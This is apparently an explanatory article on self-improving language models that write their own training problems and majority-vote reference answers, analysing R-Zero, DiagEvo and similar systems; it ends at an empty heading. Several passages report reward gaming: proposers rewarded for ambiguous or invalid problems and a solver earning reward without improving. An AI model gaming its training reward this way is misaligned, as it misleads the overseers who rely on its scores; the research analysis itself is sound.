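# Reliability of model-generated training problems and reference answers in self-improvement

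## How a model writes its own training problems and answers

Developers often finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires many problems, each with a correct answer. People can write both, but the work is slow and expensive, and few people can do it in difficult subjects. Since 2025, several research groups have therefore let the model write the problems and produce the answers too.

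Some of the problems a model writes may make no sense, and some of its answers may be wrong. Without a human answer key, these mistakes can go unnoticed during training.

The copy of the model that writes the problems is the proposer (papers also call it the challenger, questioner or teacher). The copy that trains on them is the solver. The reference answer is the answer the solver's attempts have to match, whether or not it is correct.

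### Training on answers that a program can check

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open language models, named this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An attempt earns a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise, regardless of the reasoning that led to the answer. In mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from the attempt and compares it with the reference answer. In programming, it runs the attempt against a set of tests.

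Rewards still have to become changes in the model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of five attempts match the reference answer. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the matching attempts each get an advantage of +1.22 and the others get −0.82. The update makes the matching attempts more probable and the others less probable. If all five match, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

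GRPO works with any reward, and *DeepSeekMath* used a learned scoring model. In RLVR the reward depends on the reference answer, so training pushes the solver toward that answer even if it is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, notes that GRPO amplifies everything the check accepts, including mistakes. Human answer keys contain mistakes too. The survey reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are wrong. But a key written by the model in training is likely to share that model's mistakes, while the mistakes in a human key have no particular connection with them.

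### Where the reference answer comes from

A majority vote usually replaces a human-written answer key. The solver answers the same problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the reference answer, even if it gets less than half the votes. A reference answer produced by a model is called a pseudo-label. The agreement rate is the share of answers that match the most common one. It measures how consistent the solver is, but a pseudo-label with a high agreement rate can still be wrong because the solver may repeat the same mistake.

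Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, considered having the proposer, which writes each problem, also supply the answer, but decided against it for mathematics. The proposer and solver start from the same pretrained model, so there is no reason to trust the proposer's solution over the solver's. They use a vote for arithmetic and algebra, where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. For programming, where checking is easier, the proposer writes five test cases, and the solver's reward is the share that its program passes. The proposer also writes the expected outputs for those tests, and these can be wrong.

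Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, describe a system called PasoDoble that takes the reference answer from the proposer. They concede that this would require a proposer stronger than the solver, which is unrealistic when both are copies of one model, so they give the proposer passages from a corpus of mathematical text to work from. The proposer also earns no reward for a problem if the solver matches its answer in 20% of attempts or fewer. This should remove many wrong answers, but presumably also some problems that were only hard.

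Reference answers are more reliable when they come from running a program. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) summarises Absolute Zero, a 2025 system that generates tasks built around programs and checks solutions by executing code. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a similar scheme in which the proposer writes a program and an input, and a deterministic environment runs the program to produce the reference answer.

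A document can also supply the answer. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a document and writes a question along with an answer extracted from it, and the solver has to answer without the document. The answer then rests on an outside text instead of the model's memory. The model still extracts the answer, however, and *SPICE* counts a question as valid once it is correctly formatted and parsable. *Search Self-play* (2025) starts with a known answer from a prepared set, and the proposer searches for material and writes a question to fit that answer. To check that the question leads to the answer, the solver then has to recover the answer from the proposer's search results.

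How a system gets its problems is a separate choice from how it gets its answers, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts the two on separate axes. *TTRL* (2025) takes real problems that lack answers and labels them by majority vote, so its labels can be wrong but its problems are as sound as the test they came from. In *SeRL*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that starts from 500 real problems, writes new ones in the same style, and labels those by vote. The system in *R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), starts with no problems. Label accuracy measured on real problems does not carry over to a system that invents its problems, since invented problems can be flawed in a way that real ones rarely are.

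| System | Problems | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| *TTRL* | Real, without answers | Majority vote |
| SeRL, by Fang and colleagues | Invented, on the model of 500 real ones | Majority vote |
| Self-Questioning Language Models, by Chen and colleagues | Invented, on a given topic | Majority vote in mathematics, the proposer's tests in programming |
| R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues | Invented, from a general prompt | Majority vote |
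| PasoDoble, by Zhang and colleagues | Invented, from passages of text | The proposer |
| SPICE, by Liu and colleagues | Invented, from documents | The document |
| *Search Self-play* | Invented, to fit a known answer | The known answer |
| Absolute Zero | Invented, as programs with inputs | Running the program |

### R-Zero, step by step

R-Zero is the clearest example of a model that trains on its own problems and answers, and much later work uses it as a point of comparison. Huang and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them separately. A round is one cycle of writing problems, labelling them and training on them.

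A round opens with the proposer's training, while the solver stays frozen. The prompt casts the proposer as an expert setter of competition problems and requests something new that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem 10 times. If p is the agreement rate, the proposer's basic reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

A problem gets a reward of 1 if 5 of the 10 answers agree, and 0.6 if 3 or 7 agree. If all 10 agree, the problem is too easy and the reward is 0. If all 10 differ, each answer has one vote and the reward is 0.2.

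R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition from this score. It groups problems in the batch that share much of their wording, and each problem loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. For example, if a group makes up a quarter of the batch, each problem in it loses 0.25. The score cannot fall below zero, and a badly formatted problem automatically gets zero.

The peak at one half is based on a theoretical argument. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap between the current solver and an optimal one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. The solver should therefore learn the most from problems near that point. But in R-Zero, p is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. The paper calls this the solver's "empirical accuracy", although it would be the same if the most common answer to every problem were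 wrong.

The updated proposer then writes 8,000 candidate problems for the training set, and the solver again answers each of them 10 times. R-Zero keeps a problem only if between 3 and 7 answers match the most common one, and it stores that answer as the pseudo-label. The prompt also asks the proposer for a final answer, but the solver's training doesn't use it. The filter removes problems on which nearly all attempts would earn the same reward, giving GRPO no usable training signal. Fang and colleagues filter by agreement for the same reason, and when they removed their filter, the solver learned to earn reward without getting better at the problems.

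The solver then trains on the remaining problems while the proposer stays frozen. It makes fresh attempts in groups of five, and each attempt scores 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The next round begins after 15 updates.

Training a model on problems and answers it writes itself does work for a while. Three rounds raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, by 6.49 points, even though the share of pseudo-labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged correct fell from 79% to 63% over the same rounds.

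### One problem with a 5-3-2 vote

Suppose the proposer writes the problem "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5?" The right answer is 15. One easy mistake is to let the first digit be 0, which gives 21. Another is to rule out zeros altogether, which gives 6.

The solver's ten answers split 5-3-2, so the agreement rate is 0.5. At that rate, the proposer receives the full reward of 1, minus any repetition penalty, and the problem passes the filter.

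If the five votes went to 15, the pseudo-label is right. If they went to 21, with three for 15 and two for 6, the pseudo-label is wrong. Now let the solver make five fresh attempts in training and arrive at 15, 15, 21, 21 and 6. The label decides what happens to them:

| Solver's answer | Pseudo-label 15 (right) | Pseudo-label 21 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 15, two attempts | reward 1, advantage +1.22 | reward 0, advantage −0.82 |
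| 21, two attempts | reward 0, advantage −0.82 | reward 1, advantage +1.22 |
| 6, one attempt | reward 0, advantage −0.82 | reward 0, advantage −0.82 |

With the wrong label, the update makes the leading-zero slip more likely and the correct count less likely. The attempt that ended in 6 still gets the correct reward, so a wrong label does not make every reward wrong. The system's own records look the same whether the label is right or wrong, which should concern anyone running it. In both cases, the agreement rate is 0.5, the proposer's reward is 1, the filter keeps the problem, and the average training reward is 0.4.

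A wrong answer can win a majority vote among ten samples by chance, in which case drawing more samples would correct the error. It can also win because the model is biased towards it, and then more samples would not help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two sources of error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, and point out that the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

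### Bad problems and wrong answers

The question about three-digit numbers is at least well-posed, meaning that it is clear and consistent and has a definite answer. A shortened version, "A number has digits that add up to 5. What is the number?", is not well-posed, because more than one number fits. The solver's answers might show the same 5-3-2 split, this time among 5, 14 and 23. The proposer would then earn the same reward, the problem would pass the same filter, and the solver would train toward answering 5.

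If the vote picks a wrong answer to the original question, correcting the label fixes the problem. The shortened question has no right answer, so it can only be rewritten or discarded. A single figure for "bad training data" doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

The proposer's reward can even favour problems that are not well-posed. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes how, without a validity check, a proposer can earn reward for invalid or underspecified problems that seem difficult because the solver fails to answer them.

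Huang and colleagues expected the agreement filter to help remove bad problems, because very low agreement often points to an ambiguous problem. Without the filter, the solver's average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning. But the filter's benefit does not seem to come from removing bad problems. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used a much newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to assess 200 problems from each of five R-Zero rounds. The share of invalid problems grew over the rounds, and filtering by agreement raised that share further. The filter probably had this effect because it also discards problems on which nearly all answers agree, and these easy problems are mostly sound.

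Light screening is not enough to catch contradictory conditions or wrong answers. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), the solver screens each problem and its pseudo-label, with a prompt telling it to reject any that contain leftover template text or stray markup, ask for a proof, or lack an answer. The prompt also tells it not to solve the problem and to count doubtful cases as valid. A neatly formatted problem with both faults would probably pass.

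To measure these faults, researchers have a stronger model or a person check a sample of the problems, and they treat that judge's verdicts as the truth. The judge assesses whether the problems are well-posed, or solves them independently so that researchers can count how many pseudo-labels match. Such audits are older than RLVR. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), GPT-3 wrote its own training instructions, and one of the researchers checked 200 of them by hand. The researcher found that 92% described a valid task, 58% came with a correct output, and 54% were sound in every respect.

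## What agreement among a model's answers says about correctness

An audit uses an outside judge, usually after training. During training, a system such as R-Zero has only the solver's votes, and it treats the most common answer as correct. Estimating how often that answer is correct requires probability theory and knowledge of the kinds of mistakes the model makes.

### The jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting a vote comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is right. Each voter has the same chance p of picking the right one, and voters err independently. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its chance of doing so approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

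Suppose the solver answers a problem ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each time, the solver has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and otherwise gives the same wrong one. The right answer gets six or more votes 63.3% of the time and ties 5-5 another 20.1% of the time. If half the ties go to the right answer, the label is right 73% of the time. If the solver's chance of giving the right answer is 40% instead, the label is right only 27% of the time.

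| Chance of the right answer | Wrong answers | Label right with 10 votes | Label right with 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | One, at 40% | 73% | 98% |
| 40% | One, at 60% | 27% | 2% |
| 40% | Six, at 10% each | 76% | Over 99% |

More votes help in the first row and entrench the common error in the second. The third row matters because most mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers. There the right answer doesn't need half the votes, only more than any single rival. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a general bound. If there are K possible answers, and the right one is more probable than its strongest rival by a margin Δ, then G votes produce a wrong label with a probability of at most

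(K − 1) × exp(−GΔ²/2)

The bound applies only if Δ is positive, that is, if the right answer is already the model's favourite.

The votes themselves don't reveal whether it is. For two options, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right once the votes are in. If the winner leads by d votes, the chance is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

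An 8-2 vote has a lead of six. If p is 0.6, the winner is right 92% of the time, and if p is 0.4, it is right 8% of the time. Anyone who sees only the 8-2 vote cannot tell which value of p applies.

Agreement is still informative across a large set of problems, because strong agreement is more common on problems the model can solve. *RESTRAIN* (2025) compared majority votes over 64 samples with the known answers to mathematics problems. Larger majorities were right more often, and accuracy dropped sharply when the majority was small. The right answer often appeared among the 64 samples but lost the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so a system that rewards its proposer for difficulty favors problems whose majority answers are more likely to be wrong.

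### Why samples from one model share errors

Ten samples from one model are independent only in the sense that, for a given problem, no sample affects the others. They all come from the same weights, so if the model tends to misread a problem, every sample is prone to the same mistake.

*Jury Theorems*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes the same difficulty for human juries. Jurors who see the same misleading witness tend to err together, even if they never speak to each other. Their votes are independent only when everything they share is held fixed, and sometimes the shared evidence points the wrong way, making each juror more likely to be wrong than right. A very large jury is therefore about as reliable as its evidence, and its chance of being right levels off below 1 as it grows.

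The accuracy of majority voting over a language model's answers is limited to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Wang and colleagues prove this for problems with two possible answers. They also show that errors from unlucky sampling shrink exponentially with the number of votes.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, found that a model's most common answer was wrong on more than a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test of competition mathematics. This held for both models they tested, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

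Two studies of questions about videos show that a model's samples can share the same error, so even a unanimous vote can be unreliable. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three samples from a Gemini model scored 77.38, below the 78.54 of a single call. The samples repeated the same misreadings, such as counting one object twice when it appeared in two shots. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) compared votes with answers that a program had computed. For its smaller model, all eight samples agreed on a wrong option in 21.3% of cases. Video questions are hard, and these rates may not carry over to mathematics.

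Different models share errors too. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In the fitted model, shared errors cause some failures however many language models vote.

### What the 3-to-7 filter selects

R-Zero trains on problems where 3 to 7 of the solver's ten answers agree. To see how this affects the labels, suppose the proposer writes 1,000 problems (all numbers in this example are made up). The solver has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly on each of 800 easy problems and a 0.4 chance on each of 200 hard ones. Each problem has one possible wrong answer, and ties split evenly between the two answers.

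- Before filtering, nearly all the easy problems get a right label, and so do 27% of the hard ones. Label accuracy is 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 26.7%, or about 85%.
- The filter keeps an easy problem only if the solver has an unusually bad run and at least three of its ten answers are wrong. This happens 7% of the time.
- It keeps a hard problem 82% of the time, because a solver with a 0.4 chance usually produces a split vote.

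| | Problems | Right labels | Kept by the filter | Kept with a right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 799 | 56 | 55 |
| Hard | 200 | 53 | 164 | 51 |
| All | 1,000 | 85% of all labels | 220 | 48% of kept labels |

The filter changes no labels, but label accuracy falls from about 85% to about 48% because hard problems go from a fifth of the set to three quarters of it. Among the hard problems, accuracy rises slightly, from 27% to 31%, because the filter drops those on which eight or more answers agree on the mistake. With 100 votes and the same band of 30% to 70% agreement, the filter would drop practically every easy problem, and about 2% of the remaining labels would be right.

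The size of the drop in accuracy depends heavily on the assumption that wrong answers to the hard problems concentrate on one value. If they were instead spread evenly over six values, accuracy would still fall, from about 95% before the filter to 83% after it.

Results on real problems point in the same direction. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, had Qwen3-4B answer 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each and compared the votes with the known answers. When at least half the attempts agreed, the most common answer was right 87% of the time. Among the 9,218 problems on which no more than six attempts agreed, the figure was 69%, excluding the 28% on which no answer got half the votes. R-Zero's filter would also keep many of the excluded problems. On one problem, whose answer is 296, six of the eight attempts made the same mistake.

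GRPO also gives each attempt that matches the label more weight when fewer attempts match it. If a share f of the attempts in a group match, each matching attempt gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is 0.65 when 70% match and 1.53 when 30% match. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that a wrong label backed by a small minority can therefore have a disproportionate effect on the update. It proposes rewarding a majority answer only when the votes are concentrated and the top answer leads the others by a wide margin, which is close to the opposite of R-Zero's rule.

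### Why the filter can still help

Huang and colleagues defend the filter as a way to remove ambiguous problems, and the solver's scores did fall when they switched it off, by 1.72 points in mathematics and 4.46 in general reasoning. (Their text puts the second drop at over 6 points, but the 4.46 comes from their own table.)

This is compatible with the calculation above, partly because the two arguments concern opposite ends of the filter. In the example, every problem has two possible answers, so the most common answer always gets at least five votes and the filter removes only problems with high agreement. Huang and colleagues discuss problems where no answer gets more than two votes out of ten. Those labels are probably poor, and dropping them should help. Dropping problems with eight or more matching votes removes mostly good labels. The experiment switched off both cuts together, so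 it cannot show which one mattered. The audit in *Questioning the Questions* found that filtering raised the share of invalid problems, which suggests that dropping high-agreement problems does more harm than dropping low-agreement ones does good.

The experiment also measured the solver's test scores, which depend on more than label accuracy. In the example, all five training attempts match the label on 59% of the easy problems, so the solver learns nothing from them. The filter would raise the share of training problems that produce an update from 51% to 78%, so a solver limited to 15 updates per round makes better use of the filtered set.

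But the extra updates in the example come from wrong labels. The share of training problems that produce an update from a correct label falls from 38% to 31%. So either R-Zero's unfiltered problems included more trivial or hopelessly hard ones than the example assumes, or training on wrong labels does less harm than one would expect.

### Theories of training on majority votes

Published theoretical analyses differ on how much harm to expect, largely because some cover one problem at a time and others cover a whole batch.

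*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on a single problem, with a reward for the majority answer and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model's previous version. Fully optimising this objective once multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer with a 60% chance would rise to 80%. Real updates achieve only part of this increase, but repeating them drives the probability of the first majority answer toward 1, whether or not it is right. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes during training.

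They also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. In 22 cases training only strengthened the model's initial preference, and in 3 it changed whether the model's top answer was right.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that the training objective rewards consistency regardless of correctness, so a model that gave the same answer to every problem would earn the maximum reward. Long training runs can produce such a model, but early in training their models improved about as fast as models trained on true answers. That early improvement is hard to explain by analyzing each problem separately.

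Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), one of whom is the first author of R-Zero, offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training update adds up the gradients from hundreds of problems, all of which change the same weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One wrong label therefore has little effect on its own, but many can matter if they push the weights in the same direction.

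When the updates from many problems are added together, the parts that share a direction grow in proportion to the number of problems, while unrelated parts partly cancel and grow only with its square root. Going from 1 problem to 256 therefore makes a shared signal 256 times as large but unrelated errors only 16 times as large. On five models, Wilson and colleagues estimated the average direction of the majority-vote update and found that it matched the direction of an update based on true answers to within measurement error.

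They also found that the pattern of errors in the rewards affected the match far more than the number of errors. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the average direction intact. Flipping the same share by a rule, so that long correct responses lost their reward and short incorrect ones gained it, reduced the cosine between the two directions from about 1 to 0.29. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated ones.)

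The two theories can both be right. The theory from He and colleagues applies when a problem's own label dominates its training, as when a model trains repeatedly on a handful of problems. With a large and varied batch, training on the other problems can overturn a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues saw this on 66 hard test problems where the model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 updates on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

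This makes R-Zero's results less puzzling, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Despite the per-step agreement, training on true answers helped more than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% after training on majority votes. The problems were also written by people, whereas a proposer in training repeats whatever earns reward. If that is one type of flawed problem, the resulting errors could well be biased in the same direction.

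### Hard and ambiguous problems earn the same reward

R-Zero rewards its proposer when the solver's answers are split, whatever the cause, so the proposer can get as much reward for an ambiguous problem as for a hard one. Over several rounds, training may even favor ambiguous problems over hard ones.

The question "How many whole numbers are there between 10 and 20?" has two possible answers: 9 if the endpoints don't count and 11 if they do. If a solver counts perfectly but reads the question each way half the time, ten of its answers will tend to split 5-5. Ten answers to a clear but difficult counting problem will also tend to split 5-5, between right and wrong, if the solver gets it right half the time.

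As the solver gets better at the difficult problem, its answers agree more often, and the proposer's reward for similar problems falls toward zero. Better counting doesn't settle whether the endpoints count, so the ambiguous question keeps its reward until the solver habitually chooses one reading. The proposer can then look for another ambiguity. This follows from the reward formula and is not a measured effect, although it fits the growing share of invalid problems in R-Zero's later rounds.

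The theoretical argument for a peak at one half does not rule this out. This argument concerns the gap between the current solver and an optimal one, but an ambiguous question has no correct answer for an optimal solver to reach. The solver can learn only a convention from the label. *Learning What to Practice* nevertheless keeps the same reward in its own system.

Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, object to the reward for a different reason. If the solver makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree completely and the proposer gets no reward, just as if the problem were easy. They add a bonus for problems on which three solvers disagree. Two are versions of Qwen3-4B that differ only in how randomly they sample, and the third is a small Llama model. If both Qwen versions always answer A and Llama always answers B, the bonus rewards a disagreement that no number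 of samples from Qwen would reveal.

Their solver scored 1.34 points higher on competition mathematics than a solver from R-Zero's first round, but 0.60 points lower on easier school problems. Their proposer had an extra round of training, so the new reward may not account for all of the gain. The reward also doesn't solve the problem of ambiguity, because a question with two readings can cause two models to disagree as easily as ten samples from one model.

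## Label accuracy in systems that start with no outside data

Label accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points over three to five rounds in R-Zero, DiagEvo and VisPlay. DiagEvo is a later system that builds on R-Zero, and VisPlay applies R-Zero's method to images. None of the three starts with problems or answers, although VisPlay starts with a collection of images.

### R-Zero with GPT-4o as the judge

Huang and colleagues ran their main audit on Qwen3-4B-Base. For each of the first three rounds, they took 200 problems that had passed the agreement filter and compared the pseudo-labels with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. The labels matched 79% of the time in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three.

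With samples of 200, the 95% intervals for the three rounds are 73% to 84%, 62% to 75%, and 56% to 69%. These intervals account only for sampling error. The drop from the first round to the third is 16 points, with an interval of 7 to 25, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The drop from 69% to 63% between the second and third rounds could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o answered every problem, whether or not it was well-posed. If a problem had two readings and GPT-4o used the same one as the solver, the label counted as right. The 79% therefore measures agreement with GPT-4o and may include problems that have no right answer.

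Huang and colleagues also tested the solver, as it stood after round one, on the three sets of problems and scored it against GPT-4o's answers. It got 59% on the first set, 53% on the second and 47% on the third. They conclude that the proposer was writing harder problems and that this made the solver's vote less reliable.

Chengsong Huang, the paper's first author, told VentureBeat that the biggest challenge in practice was generating good, new and progressively harder questions, not answers. The audit suggests that the answers were also a serious problem.

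### R-Zero with Gemini as the judge

An appendix to the same paper contains a second audit, with Gemini as the judge and a sample of 500 problems. Its figures are lower in every round that both audits cover, and it also includes a fourth round.

| Round | GPT-4o as judge (95% interval) | Gemini as judge (95% interval) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% (73–84) | 71.0% (67–75) | 8.0 (1–15) |
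| 2 | 69.0% (62–75) | 56.2% (52–60) | 12.8 (5–21) |
| 3 | 63.0% (56–69) | 48.8% (44–53) | 14.2 (6–22) |
| 4 | No figure | 42.2% (38–47) | No figure |

Sampling luck does not explain the gap, since none of the three intervals includes zero. It could explain why the gap seems to widen.

The two samples may not be comparable, however. The GPT-4o audit used filtered problems, but Huang and colleagues do not say whether the Gemini audit did. They also mention a single sample of 500 without giving the number for each round. The intervals above assume 500 per round, which is consistent with every percentage in the Gemini audit being a multiple of 0.2. The two audits may also come from different training runs. The paper gives the solver's mathematics score after three rounds as 49.12 beside Gemini's figures, but as 49.93 and 49.07 elsewhere.

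This gap most likely comes from the judges, which make different mistakes and may treat flawed problems differently. A difference in filtering would probably not produce it, because filtering tends to lower label accuracy. An unfiltered sample should therefore score higher than a filtered one, but Gemini's figures are lower.

The accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell sharply in both audits. After three rounds, it was 63% in one and about 50% in the other. Citing only the 63% makes the labels look more accurate than the paper's own evidence suggests.

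### Larger models and shared weights

The Gemini audit also covered two smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and a variant in which one model plays both roles. Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±4 points.

| Round | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 4B, one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 53.4% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 50.8% | 52.2% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
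| 4 | 44.0% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 33.8% |

Model size made almost no difference to label accuracy over the range tested. The three standard systems are never more than 3.4 points apart, which is within the range of chance, although the 4B model is much better at mathematics than the 0.6B model. This makes sense because each proposer is rewarded most when its own solver's answers are split, so a stronger solver gets harder problems.

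The smallest model peaked after round one, when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model improved until round three, when only 49% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong labels are not the main cause of the later decline in performance.

The single-model variant's label accuracy was 7.6 points below the standard system's at the start and 16.2 points below it by round three. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that solves its own problems becomes overconfident because of its internal biases. For example, a model with a mistaken rule about probability might write problems that depend on the rule and then consistently give the same wrong answers.

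They did not test this explanation, and it calls for caution because the standard system's proposer and solver also start as copies of one model. In the variant, however, every update for writing problems also changes the model that solves them, which could have made it a worse solver. But after round one its mathematics score was only 0.75 points lower than the standard solver's (47.31 against 48.06), which seems too little to account for a 7.6-point difference in label accuracy. The problems themselves, or how the model's errors relate to them, probably contributed.

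### R-Zero over ten rounds

Unlike these two audits, *Questioning the Questions* separates flawed problems from wrong answers. It reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base and used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge 200 unfiltered problems. The judge first decided whether each problem was valid, then worked out reference answers for the valid ones. Only the valid problems counted toward label accuracy.

The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five, and was 49.0% in round ten. Only 27.64% of the problems that R-Zero's filter kept in round five were valid, so nearly three quarters of the problems available for training had no proper answer for a label to match.

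In round one, GPT-4o agreed with 79% of the labels it audited on filtered problems, while GPT-5.6-Sol accepted only 76.5% of the problems before filtering. The two figures come from different runs and are close enough that chance could explain the difference. Still, they suggest that GPT-4o approved some labels for problems that a stronger judge would have rejected.

On valid problems, label accuracy started at a level similar to that of the paper's own system but fell to 2.06% by round ten. That figure matches two correct answers out of 97 problems, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 7%. Missing answers and unresolved comparisons count as wrong.

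The solver got 2% of its training problems right but still averaged 34.60 across seven mathematics tests. Repetition may explain the difference. By round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a filtered sample. If the proposer kept writing variants of a few problems that the solver consistently got wrong, the solver's label accuracy could fall to nearly zero while its other skills declined less. The 97 problems would then amount to far fewer independent tests, and the true uncertainty would be wider than the interval.

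### DiagEvo and answers checked by people

The most trustworthy reference answers come from the audit of DiagEvo, which *Learning What to Practice* introduced in September 2026. In each round, the researchers took 200 problems written by a proposer and had a much stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max, answer each one 16 times. People then checked the model's most common answer to every problem and corrected the mistakes. The solver, Qwen3-8B-Base, labeled each problem with the most common of its own 12 answers.

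The study compared three training methods. The simplest resembles R-Zero and keeps only problems with an agreement rate between 25% and 75%. Its label accuracy fell from 83% (95% interval: 77% to 88%) in round one to 65% (58% to 71%) in round five.

That decline is slower than R-Zero's drop of 16 or 22 points in three rounds. The larger model may not be the reason, since the problems, the judge and the number of votes also changed. The 83% and 65% are also not exactly the accuracy of the labels the solver learned from, because DiagEvo had the solver vote after it had trained on the round, whereas the training labels came from the solver before that training.

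DiagEvo's first addition is a memory of the solver's past errors. After each round, a small outside model compares an attempt whose answer differed from the pseudo-label with one that matched it, and looks for the earliest step where their reasoning differs. In one case, two attempts at a logarithmic equation found the same two candidate solutions, but only one attempt checked them against the original equation. The memory stored the cause in general terms, as a failure to check solutions against the original restrictions. In later rounds, DiagEvo prompts the proposer to write some problems that target a stored cause.

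The comparison relies on the pseudo-label, so a correct attempt can be stored in the memory as an error. The memory still seems to have helped. On the same 200 round-five problems, the solver trained with it labeled 72% correctly, compared with 65% for the plain version.

**A clear lead in the vote.** The second addition is another filter. Let p1 be the share of votes for the most common answer and p2 the share for the runner-up. DiagEvo trains on a problem only if

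p1 ≥ 1.6 × p2

and p1 is still between 25% and 75%. With 12 votes, a 6-3-3 split passes because 6 is more than 1.6 × 3 = 4.8. A 6-4-2 split fails because 6 is less than 6.4. R-Zero's rule would accept both, since it ignores the runner-up. When the solver gives only two different answers, the only splits that pass are 8-4 and 9-3: a 7-5 lead is too small, and 10-2 is too much agreement.

The rule removes close votes that a few more samples might overturn. It should also remove many ambiguous problems on which the solver's answers are split between two readings. It cannot detect a mistake that most of the samples share, as *Learning What to Practice* acknowledges. For example, the rule keeps the earlier 5-3-2 vote on three-digit numbers whether its label is right or wrong.

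With both additions, label accuracy on the round-five problems was 75%. This figure covers all 200 problems, including any that the new filter would have rejected, so it reflects how the filter changed the solver through training. Accuracy is probably higher among the labels that pass the filter.

The increase from 72% to 75% is a difference of six problems and could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the increase from 65% to 75%, a difference of 20 on identical problems. Adding the lead rule also raised the solver's average score on five mathematics tests by 1.4 points. A looser threshold of 1.2 and a stricter one of 2.0 both gave slightly lower scores than 1.6.

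### Images and video

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer a picture and has it write a question about the picture. The rest of the method is close to R-Zero's, including the reward for split answers and a majority vote for the label. The pictures come from an existing dataset, but the system does not use the dataset's questions or answers.

For the audit, the proposer from each round wrote questions about the same 200 images, and ChatGLM-Flash judged the labels. Accuracy fell from 72% to 65% to 61% over three rounds, a total drop of 11 points (95% interval 2 to 20). The fixed image set rules out a change in images as the cause.

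Majority voting was even less accurate on video. In *Tempo-Zero*, the majority answer would have been wrong on 52.5% of 7,420 questions, judged against answers computed by a program. The error rate was 56.8% for the 4B model and 48.2% for the 8B model. In 26.3% of all cases, at least one of the eight attempts was right but lost the vote. In another 14.8%, the model chose the same wrong option in all eight attempts.

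### Harder problems or a changed solver

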